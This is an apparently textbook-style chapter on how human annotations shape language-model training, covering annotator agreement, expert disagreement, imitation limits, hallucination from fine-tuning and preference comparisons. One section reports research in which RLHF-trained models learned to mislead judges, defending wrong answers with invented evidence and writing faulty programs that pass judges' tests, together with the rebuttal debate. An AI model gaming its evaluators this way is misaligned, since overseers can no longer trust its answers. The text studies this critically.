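A high agreement rate does not rule out mistakes that annotators make together, since a shared bias makes them agree more often.

Ziegler and colleagues found such a mistake in an early OpenAI project. They trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using the choices of Scale AI annotators who picked the best of four summaries. After training on 60,000 labels, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. These made up 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries.

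The annotators preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. They preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human-written summaries even more often, for 97% of posts and 89% of articles.

Annotators had a sensible reason to reward copying, since their instructions were to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of Reddit posts from each model, 26 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained on human-written summaries. But this doesn't explain why annotators ranked the human summaries so low. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that annotators were saving time by mainly checking for copying, because it is very easy to check whether a sentence appears in the source.

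Low agreement between the researchers and the annotators had been a warning. When picking the best of four options, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with the annotators only 46% of the time on Reddit summaries. Guessing would give 25%. If mistakes are independent and fall evenly on the other three options, the researchers picked the best summary about 76% of the time and the annotators about 56%. Labels arrived continuously while the model trained, which made quality control harder, and the researchers did not catch the problem in time. The closer supervision in the later summarisation project was a response to this.

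### Wrong answers that look right

Training on human approval could make such weaknesses worse, because a model gains reward for any answer that persuades a judge, whether or not it is correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Judges had three minutes to decide which answer was correct and could consult the story, which averaged about 5,000 tokens. In the other task, judges with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run their own tests on it.

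After reinforcement learning, the models were hardly more accurate, but judges approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. Judges also became worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved, before → after | Judges' error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
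| Stories, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models had learned to support wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and could pass every test a judge wrote. Only the general reward model learned from ordinary comparisons, in which users of the website Chatbot Arena chose between two models' answers. In the programming task, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for human judgement.

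Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), a team led by Aaryan Chandna and Lukas Fluri found that the training code cut the stories so short that in 86 to 88% of cases the model could not have worked out the correct answer. The reward model did not receive the story at all, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good.

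They then repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer Llama model, giving both the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human judges or retrain on the other two set-ups. They accept that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, but think the original experiment greatly exaggerated the effect.

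Wen and colleagues stood by their claim in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the article. They argued that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose because people with little time can't check a long text either. Many annotators do work under such time pressure. Even so, training offered little reward for honesty to a model that could not see the evidence, and the experiment can't show how often a model with the evidence would mislead people.

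A more recent experiment found no extra persuasive effect from preference fine-tuning, although it dealt with political opinions, which have no correct answer to check. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 people read texts on ten divisive issues and measured how far their views moved. SFT on persuasive arguments increased the shift by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the same model before that training. Further training on comparisons, using a variant of DPO, added only 0.03. The comparisons were between existing arguments, whereas in RLHF the model would have generated new arguments during training and had them judged.

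Language models can also be misled when they judge answers in place of people. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), models chose the more sycophantic of two answers about 75 to 85% of the time, while people did so about half the time.

### Do experts agree?

Experts seem the obvious choice when ordinary annotators can't tell whether an answer is right, and they agree fairly well on factual questions. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether answers from five language models were correct, and agreed 80 to 89% of the time. Some of this agreement would be expected by chance. The weakest model was right only 13.6% of the time, and two physicians who each marked that share of its answers correct at random would still agree about three-quarters of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.61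 across the five models.

Experts can disagree widely about what makes an answer good. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists score 360 answers to mental health prompts on eight aspects of safety and quality. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers, and close to 0 when it comes from the raters. The correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40 for acceptable agreement. The psychiatrists had similar training and the same instructions. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most damage.

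The three psychiatrists also disagreed consistently. On some five-point scales, two psychiatrists' average scores differed by as much as 1.69 points. In interviews, one put safety first, another cared most about keeping the user engaged, and the third emphasised cultural context. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such scores produces a compromise that represents none of these approaches. However, the sample was only three people, and pairwise comparisons might have shown more agreement, since a psychiatrist who scores everything a point lower than a colleague can still choose the same answer from a pair.

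Where experts' disagreements are closer to random, averaging helps. If a single rater's scores have reliability $\rho$, the average of $k$ raters has reliability

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

In *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing* (2026), five pathologists scored models' explanations of pathology reports. A single pathologist's scores had a reliability of at most 0.14, but the average of all five reached 0.44, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), eight to ten experts rated each simulated counselling session. Single-rater reliability was 0.20 to 0.26 on four of the five scales, and the formula predicts about 0.67 to 0.78 for the panel's average. On the fifth scale, single-rater reliability was 0.03, and the formula predicts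 only about 0.24 even with ten experts.

Hiring experts therefore does not guarantee clean training data. A developer may have to pay several experts for each answer, which is expensive, or decide which school of thought the model should follow.

### Annotators of unequal skill

Voting works well when annotators are about equally good, but can lower accuracy when they are not. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question and two others are guessing. A majority of the three is right only 70% of the time, so the developer would do better to use the first annotator's answers alone, but it is hard to know which annotator that is.

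Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate each annotator's skill during SFT, using only a record of who gave which label. Their method applies to questions with a fixed list of $K$ possible answers. It treats each label as coming either from someone who knows the answer or from a random guess. If annotator $i$ has skill $\beta_i$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ in the KL penalty), the probability of label $y$ is

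$$P(y \mid x, i) = \beta_i\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \frac{1 - \beta_i}{K}.$$

Training adjusts the model and the skill values together to make the observed labels as likely as possible. An annotator whose labels often fit the pattern the model is learning gets a higher skill value, and their labels then have more influence on the model.

Suppose there are four options and an annotator picks one to which the model gives a probability of 0.02. In ordinary SFT, this label would push the model hard towards that option. REALM multiplies this push by the share of the label's probability that comes from the first term. That share is 0.018 out of 0.043, or 42%, for an annotator with a skill of 0.9, and 0.002 out of 0.227, or less than 1%, for one with a skill of 0.1.

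The researchers tested REALM on labels from real crowd workers, using Google's Flan-T5 models, which are small by current standards. In one dataset, workers had marked whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. The researchers kept the 150 workers who agreed most with the reference labels and the 150 who agreed least. With one label per comment, the 250-million-parameter model reached 92.4% accuracy with REALM and 84.7% with ordinary SFT. With all the labels, it reached 93.5% with REALM and 84.9% with SFT on the majority vote. On a similar dataset of toxic comments, training on the majority vote gave 66.6%, compared with 70.8% for training on all the conflicting labels.

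Keeping only the best and worst workers made the differences in skill unusually large. REALM made almost no difference on a fourth dataset, where trained raters of similar quality had labelled emotions.

Although REALM is a form of SFT, its annotators choose from a list, which is closer to judging than to writing. Written demonstrations also vary in quality from one annotator to another, as Meta found when it built Llama 2 in 2023, but REALM's method does not carry over to them directly. Two good answers to the same prompt may have hardly a sentence in common, so a difference in wording is little evidence of which annotator is more skilled.

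## Can a model trained on demonstrations do better than the people who wrote them?

A model that imitates its demonstrators perfectly does about as well as they do on average, which is worse than the best of them. It can do better if developers take its most likely answer instead of sampling one at random, if each demonstrator writes mainly about what they know, or if someone removes the bad demonstrations.

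### Why imitation has a ceiling

Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the share of demonstrators who would give answer $y$ to prompt $x$. With enough demonstrations, the average SFT loss on that prompt is

$$-\sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = H(q) + D_{\text{KL}}\big[q \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big].$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures how much the demonstrators' answers vary, and training can't change it. The KL divergence is zero only when the model gives every answer exactly as often as the demonstrators do. If 5% of the demonstrators claim that socks improve blood flow during meditation, the model with the lowest possible loss will make that claim 5% of the time.

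Suppose that $k$ demonstrators contribute equally to every kind of prompt, and that the answers of demonstrator $i$ have an average quality of $R_i$. The average quality of the perfect imitator is then

$$R_{\text{model}} = \frac{R_1 + R_2 + \cdots + R_k}{k} \le \max_i R_i.$$

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that a model that reproduces its demonstrators' mix of answers can't beat the best demonstrator on average. If nine annotators write answers worth 6 out of 10 and a tenth writes answers worth 9, the model's answers average 6.3.

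The loss also doesn't reflect how much a difference between demonstrations matters. Suppose one annotator in ten writes "advantage" where the others write "benefit", and one in ten gets the date of a study wrong. The model with the lowest loss gives both the synonym and the wrong date a probability of 0.1, and a given change to either probability raises the loss by the same amount.

Real models imitate annotators imperfectly, because they are trained on few demonstrations per prompt and have knowledge from pretraining that no single annotator has. The annotators' skill therefore limits a model most strictly where the model learned its answers from them.

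### Taking the most likely answer

Developers can change how often a model gives each answer by setting its temperature $\tau$, which in effect raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1 nothing changes, and close to 0 the model almost always gives its most likely answer. The table shows how often a perfect imitator would then be right on a single question.

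| Demonstrators' answers | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.25 | Most likely answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% right, four wrong answers at 10% each | 60% | 90% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 30% right, seven wrong answers at 10% each | 30% | 56% | 92% | 100% |
| 40% right, 60% share one wrong answer | 40% | 31% | 16% | 0% |

Choosing a model's most likely answer, as sampling at a low temperature tends to do, works like a vote among the demonstrators in which the most common answer wins. The right answer always wins if 60% of them give it, and it can still win with 30% if the errors are scattered across different wrong answers. If most demonstrators share a misconception, a low temperature makes the model worse.

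The vote is less reliable for free text because the model assigns probability to each wording separately. If the 60% who are right use six different wordings equally often, and the other 40% all give the same wrong answer in the same words, the most likely wording is the wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training small models to predict moves in human chess games from an online server. They trained each model only on games by players below a certain rating. At a temperature close to 0, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. Most of the gain came from a few positions where sampling at the normal temperature would sometimes have produced a blunder.

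A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes alone don't explain the difference between a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. Moves in the stronger players' games varied less, which fits this explanation, although the researchers could measure this only in common positions. They also stress that their results show a model removing errors, not finding solutions that no human expert could find.

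In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 experts writing about fictional people and places. Each expert knew 20% of the facts and made independent random errors on the rest. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. Combining many real annotators' answers would help much less, because people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions.

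### Specialists and filters

Abreu and colleagues point out that a model can also beat every demonstrator if each writes mostly about what they know. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On an even mix of questions, each scores 60%. If each writes half the demonstrations in each field, a perfect imitator also scores 60%. If the doctor writes 90% of the medical demonstrations and the lawyer 90% of the legal ones, the imitator scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%, even at a temperature of 1. A developer can arrange this by sending medical prompts to doctors and legal prompts to lawyers.

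A model may also combine facts from different demonstrators, none of whom knew them all. If one person writes that a composer was born in a certain town and another writes which country the town is in, the model may be able to name the composer's country of birth. This depends on the model learning a general way to link facts instead of memorising each answer.

Filtering the demonstrations raises the limit on how well a model can do by changing which answers it imitates. Suppose 60% of demonstrations are right, and a checker keeps 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 demonstrations, 54 right ones and 8 wrong ones remain, so 87% of the filtered training set is right. Filtering requires a person or program that can recognise a good answer, as comparisons do. It also can't add an answer better than the best one the demonstrators wrote.

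### Meta's experience with Llama 2

To build the chat version of Llama 2, Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta (*Llama 2*, 2023) began with millions of public demonstrations, but found many of them poor in quality or too alike. Results improved notably when they replaced these with a smaller number that they paid vendors to write. One of the commissioned demonstrations was a rhyming poem to help people remember the first ten chemical elements. The finished model also differed markedly depending on which vendor supplied the demonstrations.

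The researchers then compared 180 handwritten answers with answers from their SFT model and were surprised that the model's were often just as good. They stopped at 27,540 demonstrations and moved their annotation effort to comparisons, eventually collecting more than 1.4 million.

Touvron and colleagues write that even skilled annotators vary a lot in how they write, and that a model fine-tuned on their answers learns the whole range, including the badly written ones. They add that the model's performance is "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". People are arguably more consistent when they compare two answers, so a reward model quickly learns to give the bad ones low scores. The researchers report that the worst answers gradually disappeared over successive rounds of RLHF.

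The check of 180 examples is weak evidence, since the paper doesn't report the number of ties, wins and losses or whether the reviewers knew who had written each answer. The result fits a model that had caught up with its annotators, as the theory predicts, but not one held far below them. The argument about a cap also needs qualifying, because the best annotators limit how good an occasional answer can be, while the average answer depends on all the annotators. Many researchers at Meta had initially preferred demonstrations because each one contains more information than a comparison, so the change of plan went against their expectations.

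### Facts the model does not know

A demonstration can do harm even when everything in it is true. Suppose an annotator who knows the history of meditation names the author of an obscure book. If the book never appeared in the model's training data, the model has no basis for producing that name. Supervised fine-tuning still raises the name's probability, and the model may learn to supply a plausible name whenever a question seems to call for one.

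Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this with PaLM 2-S, a Google base model from 2023, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked the model factual questions many times with different examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions and answers with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

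The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Early in training, when it had learned few of them, they did little harm. As it learned more, its accuracy on the test questions fell. The researchers fitted the relationship with a straight line:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where accuracy is in percent, and $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts the model had learned, as fractions of the whole training set. Each unknown fact did slightly more harm than a known fact did good.

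Long training on only facts that were new to the model also reduced its accuracy on test questions that the base model had consistently answered correctly. Accuracy on these questions was 56%, compared with 96% when the researchers stopped training early. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on types of question that were not in the training set.

Stopping early prevented most of the harm, and so did removing the unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown and training stopped early, the model trained on the original answers responded to every test question and got 43% right. With the new labels, it answered 59% of the questions and got 62% of those right. Correct answers therefore fell from 43% to 36% of all questions, while wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%.

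#### Guessing or forgetting?

Gekhman and colleagues took their results as a sign that the model had learned to answer without relying on what it knew. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues argue in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) that much of the harm is a kind of forgetting, in which new facts disturb old ones stored in a similar way. They reproduced the effect with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose accuracy on known facts outside the training set rose to 93% and then fell to 78% as the model learned new facts. Accuracy didn't fall when they trained the model only on known facts.

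To find out why learning new facts made a model less accurate on real places, researchers taught it invented places and the countries they belonged to. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while the codes lowered it by at most 4. If the model were just learning to guess, the codes should have lowered accuracy by a similar amount. Names that mixed realistic pieces with code had an effect between the two.

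The researchers then added a KL penalty to SFT, which penalized the model for moving away from a copy saved after the first pass over known facts. With the penalty, accuracy fell by 2 points instead of about 15, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. On Alpaca, a public set of general instructions and answers, the same penalty reduced the drop in accuracy from 7.4 points to 1.7 without making the answers less helpful.

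These experiments do not rule out learned guessing, because a model might learn to guess about realistic names but not about codes, which look like a separate kind of question. Kaplan and colleagues also counted only questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning, so they did not measure what it does when it never knew the answer.

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on that point, using longer answers. The researchers split about 3,500 demonstrations written by volunteers into separate claims and quizzed a small Qwen 3 base model on each claim. Another model rewrote each demonstration without the claims the base model couldn't recall, or replaced the demonstration with a refusal if too little was left. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people.

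| Training data | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Demonstrations without unknown claims | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

The rewritten demonstrations made the model more reliable but much less informative. It refused half the requests, mostly those about people for whom the other model had invented facts. On other tests, it also refused some requests it could have handled, including creative writing.

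In another test, Becker and colleagues kept the number of refusals in the training set the same and varied only how many of the facts in the other demonstrations the model already knew. When it knew all of them, it refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies. When it knew half, it refused only 13. Forgetting doesn't easily explain such a large change. A more natural explanation is that the first model could learn to refuse when it didn't know something, while the second also saw many demonstrations that answered confidently in the same situation. Both forgetting and learned guessing therefore seem to contribute, and a KL penalty may do little to reduce the guessing.

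### Summaries by doctors who knew more than the notes

The missing fact may also be something the annotator knew but the prompt didn't include. A doctor who summarises a hospital stay draws on conversations and observations that may not appear in the patient's notes. A model trained to write such summaries from the notes alone has to invent those details.

Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Actionable Feedback*, using 5,821 hospital stays from a public database. They fine-tuned three small open models on summaries that clinicians had written. Every model then did better on three measures of resemblance to the clinicians' summaries, but worse on three measures of groundedness, meaning how well the patient's notes support the summary.

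Products that draft medical notes collect clinicians' corrections at almost no extra cost, but these corrections may not be a safer source of demonstrations. The researchers estimate that in over 45% of the edited notes from one such product, clinicians had added something that the model's input didn't support.

Those edits are private, so the researchers simulated some by having GPT-5.5 revise each model's drafts to match the content and then the style of the clinicians' summaries. Training on the revised drafts had the same effect as training on the summaries. In a second version, GPT-5.5 identified the edits that the notes didn't support and reversed them before training. The results for Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion parameters, were typical.

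| Training data | Overlap with clinicians' medical terms (0 to 1) | Claims supported by the notes |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.25 | 90% |
| All edits | 0.38 | 75% |
| Supported edits only | 0.37 | 88% |

Filtering out unsupported edits kept nearly all the improvement in resemblance and removed most of the harm. Nurse practitioners who read summaries from ten hospital stays broadly agreed. In eight of the ten cases, they judged the original model better grounded than the one trained on all edits, but they judged it better grounded than the one trained only on supported edits in just one case.

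Real clinicians in a hurry may edit differently from GPT-5.5. Some details may also have looked unsupported only because the database was missing notes. The choice of filter matters too, since groundedness recovered less fully when Claude Opus 4.8 did the filtering. Even so, the experiment shows that resemblance to an expert's answer is a poor test on its own, because a model can score well by adding the kinds of detail an expert would include, whether or not it has evidence for them.

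### Demonstrations from stronger models

Developers can also raise the limit that demonstrations place on a model's performance by having a stronger model write them instead of people, a practice known as distillation. Early results were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on answers from ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated the models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. But on tasks that the training data did not cover well, the models closed little or none of the gap between the base model and ChatGPT. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy, and the raters had largely missed the difference.

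Distillation has worked much better for reasoning. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, most of them containing long worked solutions. One of these, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the same base model. R1 itself solved 79.8%, so the fine-tuned model came close to R1 but did not surpass it.

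The working seems to be an important part of the difference. A worked solution breaks the problem into steps that the student can learn to produce one at a time, while a final answer gives only the result. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), cites several studies in which models fine-tuned without the working did substantially worse or generalised poorly. Longer solutions often help, but one study found that accuracy falls again when they become too long, and that the best length depends on the difficulty of the task and the ability of the student. The working can't explain the whole difference, because the 2025 students also started from much better base models than those of 2023.

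The survey also describes cases where solutions paraphrased by a model worked better than solutions written by people, even when the paraphrases contained errors. Factors other than a demonstration's quality therefore matter too, and some methods choose the teacher's solutions to which the student already assigns the highest probability. But the survey lists overfitting and limited generalisation among the weaknesses of plain imitation, and many of the newer methods it covers combine SFT with reinforcement learning.

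Factual knowledge has remained harder to pass on. Becker and colleagues also fine-tuned their Qwen model on Tülu 3's mostly model-written demonstrations. It then scored 71.7% on a test of following instructions, compared with 57.5% after training on the much smaller set written by volunteers. In the biographies, however, the share of supported claims was slightly lower, at 34.4% compared with 36.0%.

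Distillation is also of limited use to the developer of the strongest model, because there is no better model to imitate. To improve further, that developer has to select the best of its model's own answers, or find people and programs that can judge answers better than anyone available can write them.

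## How far can comparisons lift a model, and what stops them?

Comparisons can train a model to write better answers than the people it first imitated. The best-known early evidence is OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project, in which people preferred a model's summaries to the human-written ones it had learned from. Those human summaries were easy to improve on, however, and later work has shown where the gains stop.

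### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts that included a short summary by the poster. They kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, about two-thirds of them about relationships, and trained GPT-3-style models to reproduce the summaries through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then worked in rounds. In each round, annotators compared pairs of summaries from several sources, including the latest model, the SFT model and the original posters. The researchers then trained a reward model on all the comparisons so far and used it for RLHF. By the end they had 64,832 comparisons.

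In 61% of comparisons on posts outside the training set, people preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summary to the one the Reddit user had written. The figure was only 43% for an SFT model ten times as large, and about 70% for the feedback model with 6.7 billion parameters.

Some of the feedback models' advantage came from length, because they had learned to write summaries near the upper limit. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted people's choices from which system wrote each summary and how much longer one was than the other. With the difference in length set to zero, the larger feedback model still won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of its lead over the SFT model of the same size.

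Annotators also rated summaries from 1 to 7. The larger feedback model got full marks for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the SFT model and 23% for the Reddit users. It improved most on coverage, or how much of the important information a summary included.

The researchers then gave the models news articles, without any further training.

| Source of the news summary | Average length (characters) | Average quality (1 to 7) |
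|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, SFT on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B model, comparisons on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, SFT on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written reference | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The feedback model came close to a model trained on news summaries, although its summaries were little more than half as long. But copying the start of the article easily beat the human references (bottom row), which casts doubt on the references. Stiennon and colleagues looked at 20 articles where annotators had strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, probably because its author expected readers to have seen the headline, and in 10 it contained information not in the article.

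### The missing baseline

The Reddit summaries have a similar weakness. The people who wrote them were not trying to meet OpenAI's standards, but the annotators who later judged the summaries had learned to apply those standards. The SFT model therefore imitated one group and was judged by another that was better prepared. It had plenty of examples to train on, about 117,000 summaries or nearly twice the number of comparisons, but too few good ones.

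A fair test would have needed an equally costly set of summaries written by the trained annotators, which was beyond the project's budget. Without it, the experiment can't separate the effect of comparisons from that of careful annotators. InstructGPT has a similar problem, because its comparison-trained version had more labels in total than its SFT baseline.

A year later, largely the same OpenAI team ran a matched experiment in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). The same trained annotators both wrote summaries of passages from novels and compared summaries written by a 6-billion-parameter model. The team fine-tuned versions of the model on about 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations. Starting from each of the first two versions, they then collected about as many comparisons as that version had demonstrations, trained a reward model and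 ran one round of reinforcement learning.

The model with 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as the one with 10,000 demonstrations. The model with 10,000 of each clearly beat the one with 20,000 demonstrations. Replacing half the demonstrations with comparisons therefore made little difference at first, but helped once the model wrote fairly well. The advantage is larger when measured in annotators' time, since they made three comparisons in the time it took to write one summary.

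This is better evidence than the Reddit result, because the same people supplied equal numbers of both kinds of label. It still covers only one task and one fairly small model from 2021. Every model trained on comparisons had first been trained on demonstrations, so the experiment does not show what comparisons can do alone.

Careful human writers were also harder to beat than Reddit users. For 40 popular books published in 2020, Wu and colleagues paid two annotators per book to read it and write a summary. Just over 5% of the summaries from their best model, which had 175 billion parameters, scored 6 out of 7, as some human summaries did. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. The two results differ in more than the quality of the human summaries, because a whole book is harder to summarise than a post.

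### Better answers have to turn up

When annotators compare a model's own answers, they can only choose from what it produces. If a share $p$ of its answers is excellent, the chance that $N$ independent samples include at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

| Share of excellent answers | 2 samples | 16 samples | 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 56% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 2% | 15% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 23% |
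| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a model writes an excellent answer 5% of the time, only about one pair in ten will include one for an annotator to pick, but a set of sixteen samples is more likely than not to include one. Drawing more samples doesn't help if the model never writes an excellent answer.

Taking more samples also brings smaller and smaller improvements. A simple way to use a reward model is best-of-N, in which the language model writes $N$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose answer quality follows a bell curve and the scores are perfect. The best of 16 answers is then on average 1.77 standard deviations better than a typical answer, and the best of 1,000, which takes over sixty times as many samples, is 3.24 better.

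Training in rounds can improve a model more than sampling from it once. Each round makes some rare answers common, and annotators may then start to see answers that were previously too rare to appear. This is one reason to collect new comparisons from the latest model, as the summarisation project did. If the answers in the first round don't differ in any way worth rewarding, more rounds don't help, and the developer may need a demonstration.

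### Learning from pairs of weak answers

Comparisons can also improve a model when both answers in a pair are worse than what the model already writes. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that the difference between two weak answers can indicate how to improve, and that the model can take that improvement further than the better answer does.

The researchers first showed this with bold section headings, which are easy to count. A small Llama model averaged 5.9 headings per answer, and they trained it on answers with two or three, using either SFT or DPO.

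| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with three | 4.4 |
| DPO, three preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three preferred to three | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards using three headings, which made it worse for this purpose. DPO taught it that more headings were better, and it turned nearly every word into a heading, even though no answer in the training data had more than three.

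A more realistic test used the 8-billion-parameter SFT model from the Tülu 3 recipe, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills. The recipe's own comparisons used answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters, and having GPT-4o judge them cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues replaced these comparisons with pairs of answers from two small Qwen 2.5 models and always marked the larger model's answer as better. These labels matched GPT-4o's choice about 80% of the time.

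Training with DPO to prefer a 3-billion-parameter model's answers over those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one raised the Tülu model's average score to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 from Tülu 3's original comparisons. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged only 57.5, but it scored 63.1 on a hard mathematics test where the Tülu model started at 31.2, so some of the improvement may be ordinary learning from a better teacher. That does not explain the gain from another pair, in which a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers were preferred to those of a 1-billion-parameter one. The larger Llama scored 75.7% on school mathematics, about the same as the Tülu model's initial 76.0%, but training on this pair raised the Tülu model to 81.5%.

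After researchers removed strong models' answers from an existing set of comparisons, SFT on the weaker preferred answers that remained lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average score from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same pairs raised the score from 63.9 to 64.5.

The researchers explain this with a simpler model, a classifier that draws a straight boundary between two classes. Its parameters form a vector, and it improves as that vector turns towards the correct one. Training it to prefer one teacher's labels to another's moves its vector along the difference between the two teachers' vectors. If the first teacher is more accurate, that difference points partly towards the correct vector, even when both teachers are worse than the classifier. The difference also contains the teachers' errors, but with thousands of parameters these rarely line up with the classifier's errors. For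 a classifier that is right 80% of the time and teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time, at least 90% of possible pairs of teachers help once there are more than 2,000 parameters. Training for too long still does harm, because the teachers' errors accumulate. This shows how weak pairs can help, but language models are far more complicated, so weak pairs may not always help them.

The gains also have limits in practice. The researchers tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with GPT-4o rating answer quality from 1 to 5. Results improved as the difference in quality grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. When the preferred answers came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was much weaker than the Tülu model, the improvement was smaller than expected from the difference in quality.

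Training the Tülu model with DPO to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers over those of 32- or 14-billion-parameter models made it worse. Both answers in these pairs were much better than what Tülu could write, and DPO lowered the probability of both. The researchers suspect that Tülu was learning to avoid good behaviour.

No person labelled the Qwen pairs, so it is unclear how well this would work with human judgements. If it does work, annotators could improve a model by comparing answers worse than its own, provided they can tell which of two answers is better.

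### Better answers have to be recognisable

Annotators can only reward improvements they notice, and these may get harder to notice as the model improves. In the summarisation project, two annotators agreed about 71% of the time on pairs of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model, but only about 60% of the time on pairs from the feedback model of the same size. If annotators make mistakes independently, each was right about 82% of the time on the first set and 73% on the second, and the information in each label fell by half, from 0.32 bits to 0.16.

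The 60% figure has a standard error of about 6 points, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The reward model's agreement with annotators also fell, from 70% on the SFT model's summaries to 62% on the feedback model's, with smaller standard errors. A developer who keeps improving the same model may therefore need more comparisons, or better judges, for each further improvement.

For some tasks, judging is too slow from the start. Judging a summary of a book requires reading the book, and Wu and colleagues estimated that this would make each label more than 50 times as expensive. They split the books into passages instead. A model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. Annotators judged each summary only against the text the model was given at that step.

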